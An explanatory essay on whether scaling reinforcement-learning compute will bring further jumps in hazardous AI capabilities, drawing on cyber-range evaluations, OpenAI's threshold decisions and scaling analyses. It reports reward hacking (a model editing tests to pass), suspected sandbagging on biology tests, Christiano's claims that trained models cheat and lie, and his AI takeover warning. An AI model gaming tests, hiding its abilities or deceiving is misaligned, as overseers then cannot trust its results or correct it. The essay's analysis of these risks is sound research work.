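# Does scaling reinforcement-learning compute predict further jumps in hazardous AI capabilities?

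## How reinforcement learning trains language models, and the jumps credited to it

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program by having it attempt tasks, grading the attempts with a scoring rule, and adjusting the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Researchers applied it for decades to board games and robots. Since OpenAI released a model called o1 in late 2024, AI developers have used RL on a growing scale to make large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, better at reasoning through hard problems and using tools such as a command line. Over the same two years, the models' scores on hacking, biology and other hazardous tasks rose steeply, and OpenAI announced that its models had crossed several of its own danger thresholds.

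Researchers disagree about whether to expect more such gains from further RL. Some do, extrapolating from the gains so far. Others think each further gain will require too much computation, and a third group thinks developers will run short of tasks that a program can grade. A fourth group credits the new abilities mainly to the stage of training before RL. All four views depend on what each stage of training contributes.

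### Two stages of training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a program adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, so that the model gets better at predicting each next token in a very large body of text and code. The resulting base model can continue almost any text plausibly, which requires it to have learned a good deal of chemistry, law and programming. But a helpful, correct answer is only one of many plausible ways to continue a page that contains a question.

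Pretraining loss, sometimes called log-perplexity, is a base model's average error in predicting text that the developer held back from training. It falls smoothly as developers add computation, so they can forecast a large run's loss from small runs, although forecasting loss is not the same as forecasting any particular skill.

After pretraining, developers usually combine RL with other kinds of training, such as supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples. In RL from human feedback, the score comes from people's preferences, and the training shapes how the model behaves toward users. The disputed gains are mostly credited to RL with a verifiable reward, which is a score that a program can compute, for example by checking whether a test passes or whether an answer matches the known one. A reasoning model is one that has learned through such training to write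 out a long chain of thought before it answers.

### One step of RL on a coding task

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed public account of the procedure at scale in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They trained mainly on mathematics problems and added code later, so the coding task below is an invented example of the same steps.

Suppose the prompt asks for a function that merges overlapping bookings in a calendar, and the developer has ten tests that the model cannot see. The model writes 16 answers, which differ because it draws each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has computed. A program runs the ten tests on every answer and gives each answer a reward of 1 if it passes all of them and 0 otherwise. Each complete attempt, from prompt to scored result, is called a rollout. Say 4 of the 16 rollouts earn a 1.

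What matters next is how each rollout did against the rest of its group. With $r_i$ for the reward of rollout $i$, its advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16}).$$

The mean reward is 0.25, so each passing answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each failing one −0.25. The basic algorithm also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group (0.43), which gives about +1.73 and −0.58. The training procedure then changes the parameters to make every token in the four passing answers slightly more probable, given the text before it, and every token in the twelve failing answers slightly less probable. It also limits how far one step can push any token's probability, which keeps the model from shifting too sharply towards a few lucky answers.

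If all 16 answers pass, or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Khatri and colleagues filter such prompts out. A task is therefore useful for this kind of training only while the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

In their standard set-up, each step covers 48 prompts with 16 rollouts each, for a total of 768. Their longest run trained a fairly small model of 8 billion parameters for 7,400 steps and used 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour). They had a fixed set of about 53,000 problems and extended the RL training by going over the same set again.

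The procedure scores only the result and doesn't prescribe how to reason. The usual explanation for the long chains of thought is that a response passes more often if it works through a small case first, or corrects a mistake along the way, than if it gives an answer immediately. The update makes every token of a passing rollout more probable, including the tokens that spelled out these checks. After thousands of steps, the model writes such passages routinely. Outputs can also become too long. To stop them from "exploding" in length, which destabilised training, Khatri and colleagues cut the thinking off at about 12,000 tokens in most runs and inserted a phrase that led the model to its final answer.

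Agentic RL applies the same procedure to tasks that take many steps and use tools. The model might open files in a code repository, run a command, read the output and edit the code, perhaps hundreds of times, before a program scores the outcome. Developers call the simulated workplace, with its tasks and scoring, an RL environment. The environment can be a code repository, a website or a computer network, which is partly why people connect this training with hacking.

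### Pretraining compute, RL compute and test-time compute

When people say that "more compute" made a model better, they may mean any of three things. Pretraining compute is the computation used in the first stage of training. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic operations a processor performs. RL compute is the computation used in the RL stage, both to generate rollouts and to update the model. Test-time compute is the computation the finished model uses on one task, usually measured in tokens.

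The Chinese developer DeepSeek discloses more than most developers, but estimates of how much compute it spent on RL still differ widely. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing and AI, estimated in 2025 that the RL stage of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP and required the model to generate some 2 trillion tokens. Pretraining its base model, DeepSeek-V3, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so RL used roughly a fifth as much compute as pretraining. Khatri and colleagues put the share at only 3.75% for R1-Zero, a sibling model on the same base, which used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL. The models are not identical, and Epoch AI says its FLOP estimate has many uncertainties. Even so, a fivefold gap in one of the best-documented cases is a reason for caution about any figure for RL compute at a more secretive company.

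A good score does not indicate the size of the RL stage either. Epoch AI's other two examples are Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, whose RL took under 1% of its pretraining compute, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, whose RL took under 0.01%. Both performed impressively on standard tests, but both had first learned by imitating chains of thought from other reasoning models, so other companies had already done some of the RL behind their abilities.

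Test-time compute can raise a score without further training. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lets models use up to 100 million tokens on its simulated network attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model's progress was still rising with more tokens when it reached that limit. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that recent models gained disproportionately from larger token budgets. A comparison between an old model and a new one can therefore give different results at 2.5 million tokens, AISI's cap for its shorter tasks, than at 100 million.

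Much of the debate relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to measure general ability. Epoch AI gives each model a single score by combining its results on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The scores can be used to compare models from different years even where no one benchmark suits them all, but they do not measure hazardous skills separately.

### What counts as a jump

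A hazardous capability is an ability that could help cause severe harm, chiefly through cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, or uncontrolled action by an AI system. A jump is a gain in such an ability between successive model generations that is either large compared with the earlier trend or enough to take a model across a safety threshold its developer has stated. This definition covers both test results and companies' decisions, which deserve different degrees of trust.

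*Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., April 2025) reported an early and much-cited result. It put 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory work to language models and expert virologists. The virologists, who could use the internet and answered questions chosen to fit their own specialities, averaged about 22%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored about 44% and did better than 94% of the experts. This written test measured whether a model could diagnose a failed experiment, not whether a novice using the model could carry out the work at a bench.

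In cyber, the most useful series of results comes from "The Last Ones", an AISI range (a simulated network built for practice attacks). A full attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos Preview, averaged 22 steps and was the first to complete the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. In May AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10.

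With only ten attempts each, two equally able versions of Mythos Preview would still produce a lead of 6 to 3 or more for the newer one nearly one time in five. A real improvement is more likely because the newer checkpoint also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, where the earlier version had failed and no other model had succeeded. Nobody was defending either network, and on The Last Ones models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore limited its conclusion about the April model to small, weakly defended systems that an attacker already has access to.

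AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 of 12 completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11 (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). Their success rates were the same, but GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

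Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes substantial limitations of the test. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network was small and had automated protection but no security team to respond, and the task was narrow. A configuration error also let the models reach internal services without first doing the work that should have been needed to get there. The error makes the absolute result look better than it should, but it affects the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol less, provided the older model faced the same faulty set-up.

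### Thresholds that OpenAI declared

OpenAI classifies its models under a set of rules called the Preparedness Framework. A model that reaches "High" in a hazardous domain needs special safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical", the next level up, needs them during development too. For biology, High means roughly that the model could give a novice real help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI first applied this label in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could operate a computer. It did so as a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice in this way.

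Cyber ratings followed a similar course. OpenAI treated GPT-5-Codex, a coding model, as High for biology and chemistry but below High for cyber. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* gave GPT-5.2-Codex the same cyber rating while calling it "very capable" in the domain. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and treated it as High for cyber because it could not rule out that the model reached the threshold, though it again said that it lacked "definitive evidence". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less guarded in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), which said that this was the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. The company's formal statement is the better guide, and it shows only that by February OpenAI could no longer rule out a dangerous level of skill.

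OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyber on the basis of test results, whereas the two High labels had been precautions. A model is Critical if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems, or if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. OpenAI had warned earlier that Astra might reach that level. In *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, the company concluded that it had, after experts set the model to work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in both.

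That is a company's assessment of its own product, but outside test results support it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on the testing firm's own challenges. The success rate on CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can carry out an attack from planning to completion, rose from 27% to 59%. On a suite built around real software and hardware, it rose from 17% to 39% at the Hard level, but neither model solved any challenges at the next level, Elite.

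The latest threshold concerns AI research itself. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. According to its main determinations, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra is Critical for cyber, High for biology and chemistry, and High for AI self-improvement, and is the first model with that self-improvement rating that OpenAI has released outside the company. In the framework's 2025 version, High for self-improvement means that the model helps each OpenAI researcher about as much as a capable mid-career engineer working as their assistant would.

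On the published numbers, the new generation made a jump in one hazardous domain and showed little clear change in the others. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes "mixed changes" in biology and no distinct step up, though thezvi reports that another outside tester, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. He suspects that the model recognised some of the biology tests as tests and held back, in which case the flat scores understate what it can do. He also notes that Irregular saw no gain in cyber over GPT-6 Astra.

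| Date reported | Model | Event | Kind of entry | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | About 44% on the virology test; experts about 22% | Capability score | Götting and colleagues |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High for biology and chemistry | Company decision, precautionary | OpenAI |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High for cyber | Company decision, precautionary | OpenAI |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Finished the 32-step range in 3 of 10 attempts, averaging 22 steps; Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 | Capability score | AISI |
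| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Finished the 32-step range in 6 of 10 attempts | Capability score | AISI |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical for cyber | Company decision, based on tests | OpenAI |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | High for AI self-improvement | Company decision, based on tests | thezvi |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved Zero Energy in every completed run; GPT-5.6 Sol in none | Capability score | AISI |

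People credit RL with every entry because each falls in the years when developers were expanding RL, but the timing alone does not show that RL was the cause. A new model generation can combine a new base model, better data, a better training algorithm and more RL, and testers may also allow it more tokens. The public knows a little more than usual about o3, because OpenAI presented a chart on which it had about ten times the training compute of o1. Epoch AI argues that the chart almost certainly refers to RL, but also says that innovations in data or algorithms may have produced most of the progress in reasoning models up to then.

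The two versions of Mythos Preview come closer to a controlled comparison, since a later checkpoint of the same model probably has the same pretraining. AISI concluded that a notable jump can occur without a new release, but it did not describe what Anthropic had changed between the two versions. The company decisions are even weaker evidence about causes, because they also depend on where OpenAI set its thresholds and how much uncertainty it would tolerate. Crediting a gain to RL with confidence would require holding the base model and token budget fixed and varying only the amount of RL, which none of the comparisons in the table does.

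## The case that more reinforcement learning will bring further jumps

The argument for expecting further jumps has four premises. Most critics accept some of them and attack the rest.

1. RL produced most of the recent jumps. Researchers who credit pretraining deny this, and others point to better data or larger token budgets.
2. Developers will keep increasing RL compute by large factors. Critics reply that RL will soon use up the room in developers' budgets, or that developers will run short of tasks a program can grade.
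3. Models keep getting more capable as RL compute grows. Critics reply that each gain costs far more than the last, and some doubt that anyone can extend the measured curves at all.
4. The gains reach hazardous tasks. Much RL uses harmless material such as mathematics and ordinary software work, so the resulting skills have to carry over to hacking or biology, and researchers disagree about how far they do.

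If all four premises are true, more RL should bring more jumps. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is about 41%. The premises probably aren't independent, though, because evidence that RL caused past gains is also some evidence that more RL will cause future ones. The combined chance should therefore be higher than 41%. Even if the argument about RL fails, jumps could also come from better pretraining.

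### The o1 training chart

The best-known evidence for the third premise comes from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), published with o1 that September. It plots the model's accuracy on AIME, a 15-problem exam for the strongest high-school mathematics students in the United States, first against RL compute and then against test-time compute. In both plots, accuracy rises steadily from left to right.

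Both horizontal axes are logarithmic, so a fixed distance along them multiplies compute by a fixed factor. A straight line on such a plot means that

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_{10} C,$$

where $C$ is compute and $b$ is the number of percentage points that each tenfold increase adds. Suppose $b$ were 20, which is an invented value, since OpenAI gave no compute figures with the chart. Going from 1 unit of RL compute to 10 would add 20 points, and going from 10 to 100 would add another 20. But the first step takes 9 extra units and the second takes 90. The philosopher Toby Ord reads the same charts as evidence of poor returns. People who expect further jumps emphasise that accuracy was still rising at the right-hand edge, and that developers have been willing to pay for tenfold increases before.

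The chart is closer to a controlled comparison than the hacking results are. It appears to follow one model through its RL training, in which case the amount of RL changes while the pretraining stays the same. But models tend to write longer chains of thought as RL goes on, so the number of tokens probably changes too, and some of the apparent effect of training may come from the extra tokens.

An academic experiment from January 2025 separates the two effects better. *T1* (2025) plots AIME accuracy for a model before RL and at 30%, 60%, 90% and 100% of its RL training, under several limits on answer length from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. Readers can therefore compare earlier and later versions of the model under the same limit. The chart presents more training and longer answers as separate ways to raise accuracy. However, the number of training steps grows only about threefold from the 30%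 mark to the end, whereas the argument concerns increases of ten or a hundred times.

OpenAI also reported that GPT-4o, its general-purpose model at the time, solved 12% of the problems on AIME, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. The company then trained o1 further on programming, and the model's rating on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, rose from 1,673 to 1,807. That moved it from the 89th to the 93rd percentile of human competitors. Because the extra training started from o1 itself, a new base model can't explain the gain.

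The gains outside mathematics and programming were less even. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, o1 scored about 90% in physics, compared with 60% for GPT-4o. The score rose from 40% to 65% in chemistry, but only from 62% to 69% in biology. The new training therefore coincided with better answers in chemistry and biology, which both matter for hazardous capabilities, though the gain was smaller in biology, the subject of many of the worst fears. However, GPQA Diamond is a written exam, like the virology test.

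### The tenfold step to o3

OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, is the main example of what a large increase in RL can do. According to the company's chart, it had roughly ten times the training compute of o1. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that Nat McAleese of OpenAI singled out the increased scale of RL when describing how the company built o3. The model also outscored expert virologists on questions about their own specialities. The argument is that if one tenfold increase helped to produce that result, another should produce something comparable.

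Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* sketches what would happen if increases in RL compute like the one from o1 to o3 continued. RL compute would grow very fast until it reached the limit set by developers' total training compute, and then grow at about the same rate as the total, roughly fourfold a year. Epoch AI says that progress in reasoning models may slow at that point too. Further jumps are still compatible with this forecast, because fourfold annual growth produces a tenfold increase every 20 months, but such increases would no longer come only a few months apart.

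In mid-2025, there seemed to be plenty of room to scale up RL. Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote that laboratories were generally spending little on RL compared with pretraining. They called RL "the reason for this progress" in reasoning and software engineering, and expected billions of dollars to be spent on it. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, interviewed Chetan Rane, who leads the work on RL environments at Scale AI, which supplies training data to large AI developers. Rane said in early 2026 that more than half of the company's training work involved RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier.

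His figure is good evidence that developers were buying more RL tasks, but it describes one supplier's workload and doesn't measure how much compute the supplier's customers used for RL. Scale AI also has a commercial interest in the idea that everyone needs RL environments. Rane also said that RL needs much more compute than earlier kinds of training because the model does many calculations on every attempt at a task.

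People who expect more jumps often compare RL with pretraining, where developers found that larger runs kept producing better models. The laboratories' statements only partly support the comparison. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that o1 "consistently improves" with more RL, but that the constraints on scaling RL differ substantially from those on pretraining. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went somewhat further in a February 2026 interview. He said that his basic model of scaling had not changed since 2017, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (thezvi, 2026). Amodei thinks that progress depends on compute, the amount and quality of data, the length of training and an objective that keeps working at larger scales, along with some technical conditions for stable training.

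Nothing on that list is specific to predicting text. A reward for solving tasks could serve as the objective just as next-token prediction did, so Amodei can regard the move to RL as a continuation of the same process. But his theory is general, and he heads a company that sells these models, so it is weaker evidence than a published scaling curve would be.

### How agentic RL differs from training on mathematics problems

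Some people make the stronger claim that the early curves understate what RL can do. Those curves came mostly from questions with short, checkable answers. Developers have since moved towards agentic RL, which may teach skills that no amount of training on such questions would.

With a mathematics problem, everything the model needs is in the prompt. Now suppose the task is to find out why an online shop sometimes charges customers twice, and to fix the fault. A training episode might go like this:

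1. The training system starts 16 identical copies of the shop's software, each with a test database and a command line, so that the model can make 16 separate attempts.
2. In each copy, the model reads the task and writes an action, such as a search for the code that handles payments.
3. The environment carries out the action and returns the result as text, which joins everything the model has already read.
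4. The model chooses its next action in light of that result. It may read a file, change some code or place a test order, and it repeats the cycle perhaps 200 times.
5. When the model declares that it has finished, or reaches a limit, a program places 100 simulated orders and checks that each customer paid exactly once. The attempt earns a 1 if they all did and a 0 otherwise.
6. The training procedure compares the 16 rewards and adjusts the model as before, except that it leaves out the text that came back from the environment.

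The most obvious difference is length. An agent has to collect its own information, and what it sees at step 50 depends on what it did in the first 49. Patel and AJ point out that each round of training takes longer when the tasks do, and that the simulated computers have to stay up and respond quickly throughout, or expensive processors sit idle. Such environments are also expensive to build, and some critics regard that as the real limit on this kind of training.

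The reward also comes much later. A single 1 or 0 is the only feedback on some 200 decisions. A failed attempt may contain 190 sensible steps and a few bad ones, and the update makes all of them less probable. Training can still favor the sensible steps because it averages over many attempts.

To see how, suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts pass. As in the calendar example, each passing attempt then has an advantage of +0.75 and each failing one −0.25. Say that the model retested its repair before finishing in 3 of the passing attempts and in 4 of the failing ones. The total push on that habit is roughly

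$$3 \times 0.75 - 4 \times 0.25 = +1.25,$$

so retesting becomes more common. If the model began every attempt by listing the files, the pushes would be $4 \times 0.75 - 12 \times 0.25 = 0$, and that habit would stay about where it was. With only 16 attempts, plenty of useless habits will happen to appear more often in the successes. Training therefore needs a great many attempts to separate the helpful steps from the accidental ones, and more so as episodes get longer.

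Recovery from error matters more in long tasks too. Imagine that a model makes a serious mistake on 1% of its steps, and that any mistake it fails to repair ruins the attempt. If it notices and repairs a share $r$ of its mistakes, its chance of getting through $n$ steps is

$$\left(1 - 0.01(1 - r)\right)^n.$$

A model that makes a mistake on 1% of steps, and fails the task if any mistake goes unrepaired, has a 13% chance of completing a 200-step task if it repairs none of its mistakes, 37% if it repairs half and 82% if it repairs nine in ten. Agentic RL gives the model a lot of practice at repairing mistakes, because the environment returns error messages and failed tests, and the attempts that respond well to them are the ones that pass.

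Finally, the skills being trained look much more like those in a real job. The model has to read unfamiliar code, keep track of what it has already tried and decide when the work is good enough to hand over. Breaking into a computer network takes many of the same skills, so some researchers expect hacking skill to develop as a by-product of ordinary training.

A model can also learn the wrong behavior from an environment. Patel and AJ describe how Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited tests to make them pass instead of repairing the code, which researchers call reward hacking. A rising score during agentic RL is therefore not quite the same as rising ability, and anyone extrapolating from such scores needs separate tests that the model could not tamper with.

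### The bet on thousands of environments

Nobody can simulate every job, so developers hope that a model trained in enough different environments will pick up general skills. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes this as the laboratories' main research bet. The laboratories would train models on millions of verifiable tasks across thousands of varied environments, and expect them to learn general problem-solving, including how to make progress on an open-ended task for weeks despite mistakes and ambiguity.

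Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who wrote the essay, is doubtful, but he gives the optimists' replies to some familiar criticisms. One is that models need vastly more practice than a person to learn something. Optimists answer that a developer pays for training once and then spreads the cost over billions of uses. Another criticism is that a model doesn't keep learning after its training ends, as a new employee would. Optimists answer that models can take in more and more text during a single task, so a model might eventually be able to read six months of on-the-job experience at once. They also recall that many supposedly fundamental problems in language processing disappeared when developers applied more compute.

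Patel worries mainly about generalisation, the ability to do well on tasks unlike those in training. He cites Amodei's remark that a model may do worse with long inputs if its developer trained it on short ones. If practice on short tasks doesn't fully prepare a model for long ones, Patel asks, why should practice on office tasks prepare it to build a company from nothing? He admits that he may be reading too much into the remark. The weakness could instead be a technical problem that developers can fix by training on longer inputs.

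Several people who train models are more confident. In thezvi's account of the February interview, Amodei said he already saw plenty of generalisation beyond tasks with checkable answers. He also made the more modest claim that even without such generalisation, models would learn to do all the checkable tasks, and that these were enough to automate software engineering. A program can also check whether a model has broken into a test network, so models could keep getting better at hacking even if RL turned out to be useless for running a business.

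In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel asked his guests what could prevent superhuman AI by 2036. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, raised the same problem. He said models might become extremely good at everything people put into an environment and still stumble over the gap between simulation and reality. He thought this unlikely, because in practice RL was already producing some generalisation. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, agreed that this could be an obstacle. He described a cycle in which each new model amazes people for about a month before its weaknesses show, and the places where it has poor judgement or can't check its own work then limit how much it helps.

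Rane took a middle position, telling Kantrowitz that there was proof of some generalisation but also "fundamental limitations". He expects models from different companies to diverge as each developer chooses which activities to train for. If he is right, the choice of training environments matters a great deal, and a model might become much better at accounting without becoming any more dangerous.

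### Experiments on unfamiliar environments

Three academic works from 2026 test transfer more directly than interviews can. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* has the simplest design. It trained an agent by RL in one environment, then tested it in others that required different background knowledge and offered different actions. The trained agent usually did better than the baseline in unfamiliar environments, but it still performed significantly worse there than in familiar ones. The amount of transfer also varied a lot with the test environment, and in some cases the training made the agent worse.

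This is evidence that RL teaches a model more than the tasks it practises, but it gives little support to the idea that practice in one environment is enough. The laboratories are betting on training in varied environments, so an experiment with only one is a hard test of that bet. At least some of the experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about 7 billion parameters, and larger models may transfer more or less of what they learn.

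Choosing the right environments may be as important as having many of them. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) identifies two properties of an environment that are important for producing skills that transfer, namely how much information the agent receives about the state of its surroundings and how much planning the task demands. It also finds that having the model think step by step affects how well its skills generalise, with some trade-offs. If these results hold at larger scales, training in a handful of cluttered, complicated workplaces could teach a model more general skills than training on a thousand simple web forms.

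The third experiment comes closest to the laboratories' hopes. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that places general tasks inside a simulated computer, which the model has to explore to find the material it needs to solve them. Unlike RL on software engineering, the method requires no specialised data about agents at work, and unlike RL on plain text, it gives the model practice with tools. The researchers report that it improves generalisation. Developers have far more general text than carefully built training environments, so the method could be a cheap source of practice.

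Together, these experiments make some transfer between environments quite believable. They don't establish how transfer changes as RL compute grows by factors of ten, which the third premise depends on. They also don't show that a model trained on harmless tasks would make a large gain on a dangerous one.

### Christiano's lectures

Paul Christiano made the most alarming version of the case in three Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He argued that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, in which AI systems would pursue their own goals and control what happens on Earth, and people would be unable to stop them. Christiano helped to invent RL from human feedback and heads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on making AI systems do what people intend. He also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking for himself.

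Christiano uses RL partly to explain what goals models develop. He thinks that because developers reward high scores, they produce models that pursue high scores and will sometimes cheat or lie to get them. Penalising the cheating can lead a model to cheat more cleverly. This is a claim about models' goals, so it doesn't by itself support a forecast of greater ability, but those goals do affect how dangerous a given ability would be.

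Christiano also thinks that broader training would increase the danger. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, a report on an October press session, he said that recent incidents had done only small-scale harm, but warned that the harm might become irreversible with very powerful systems "trained on a broader distribution of tasks". On the worry about simulation and reality, the introduction to Patel's interview, *Paul Christiano* (2026), summarises his view that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that people would have very little chance of matching or controlling. If so, Patel's point about politics and business is somewhat weaker, since a model wouldn't have to be good at everything to be dangerous.

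Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that Christiano, in his second lecture, cited a test by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, as evidence of how fast AI is progressing. The test uses tasks that take a freelance worker about 10 hours. A year earlier, AI systems had completed fewer than 2% of them acceptably, and by November the figure was around 40%. He also said that AI had produced more progress in mathematics during October than in the previous decade. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes his conclusion that there was "really no evidence" that progress would slow within four years.

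The freelance result is striking because the tasks are long and resemble paid work, and agentic RL should help most with such tasks. But the result doesn't isolate the effect of RL any better than the hacking results do.

*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) reports Christiano's broader claim that the data were consistent with progress having roughly doubled in speed over the previous 6 to 12 months, despite diminishing returns and compute shortages. He based this partly on work by Anthropic and METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Infobae reports that three METR researchers spent weeks at Anthropic examining private data and reached a similar conclusion, but couldn't publish the results. Outsiders therefore have only public benchmark data, which thezvi's account describes as very noisy.

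Christiano's expectation of even faster progress depends mostly on AI systems taking over AI research. If they can do the work of Anthropic's or OpenAI's engineers, each improvement could speed up the next one. Two months before the lectures, he put the chance of sustained acceleration at 50%, and in the lectures he raised it to about two thirds. He warned that the data behind the estimate deserved little confidence. Automated researchers might well make RL more productive, for instance by building environments or finding better algorithms. But they might improve pretraining just as much, so his forecast could be right even if the returns from RL itself were falling.

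### Growth from a small base

Early gains from scaling RL may not predict later ones, because the first rounds of training may pick up the easiest improvements while RL still uses very little compute. If a developer uses 1% as much compute on RL as on pretraining, the first tenfold increase adds only 9% of the pretraining compute. The second adds 90%, and the third adds nine times the pretraining compute. Patel and AJ found that RL spending was still small in June 2025, so the step from o1 to o3 was probably one of the smaller increases and is weak evidence about what the larger ones would bring.

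One reply is that people could have said the same about pretraining, which also began with small models and whose gains continued through many large increases in compute. Amodei takes roughly this position, and the optimists in Patel's essay make the same comparison. It is a fair reason not to assume that the gains will stop. It is weaker as a forecast, because researchers had measured how pretraining loss falls across a wide range of compute, whereas the o1 chart covers one model on one exam, where accuracy can't rise above 100%.

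A second reply is that RL no longer has a small base, yet the gains have continued. Scale AI's customers were asking for much more RL by February 2026. Later that year, performance on freelance tasks rose, and AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could finish a network attack that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to complete. If RL had been giving only a brief boost, one might have expected it to fade by then. But Scale AI's workload doesn't show how much RL compute, in FLOP, went into a model like GPT-6 Astra. Without that figure, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the model's gains took ten times as much RL, which would be a good return, or a hundred times, which would be a poor one.

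## The case that returns are too poor and the room for growth too small

OpenAI doesn't disclose how much RL went into its models, but it has published charts of accuracy rising with RL compute. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), used those charts to estimate how much compute each further gain would need. He concluded that RL needs far more additional compute than other methods for the same improvement, and that its gains since 2024 took little compute only because developers had started from almost none. Epoch AI had argued six months earlier that such easy increases in RL compute would soon run out.

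Each argument is stronger if the other is right. A developer can tolerate poor returns while a tenfold increase in RL compute adds a few per cent to the training bill, or a tight budget while each tenfold increase brings large gains.

### Two slopes on the o1 chart

As Ord reads the o1 chart, 100 times more test-time compute raised AIME accuracy from about 20% to about 80%, while 100 times more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to about 66%. The original chart had no compute figures, but Ord reproduces a later version whose relative values confirm that the RL and test-time panels each span a factor of about 100.

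A factor of 100 is two tenfold increases in compute, so each tenfold increase added 30 points in the test-time panel and about 16.5 in the RL panel. Ord treats the RL slope as half the test-time slope, which means the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases. The 60-point climb that took 100 times more test-time compute would then take about 100², or 10,000, times more RL compute. Using 16.5 points per tenfold increase instead of 15 gives about 4,300 times, so a small difference in reading the chart changes the result by a factor of about two.

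Ord checks the estimate against the chart OpenAI showed at the launch of o3. Over a ten-thousandfold increase in RL compute (three tenfold steps for o1 and one more for o3), accuracy on another version of AIME rises from about 26% to 88%. That averages 15.5 points per tenfold step, close to the first figure. The gain per step apparently hadn't shrunk by o3, though a model at 88% can gain only 12 more points on that exam.

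His other check compares finished models. If RL has half the slope, ten times more RL compute should help about as much as using $\sqrt{10}$ (roughly three) times more tokens. OpenAI's charts show o3 matching o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, as the rule predicts for a tenfold increase in RL compute. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software. Ord says this would fit another tenfold increase, but he has no figure for GPT-5's RL compute, so this comparison can't test the rule. Better data or algorithms may have produced some of o3's improvement over o1, in which case the extra RL compute did even less than Ord credits it with.

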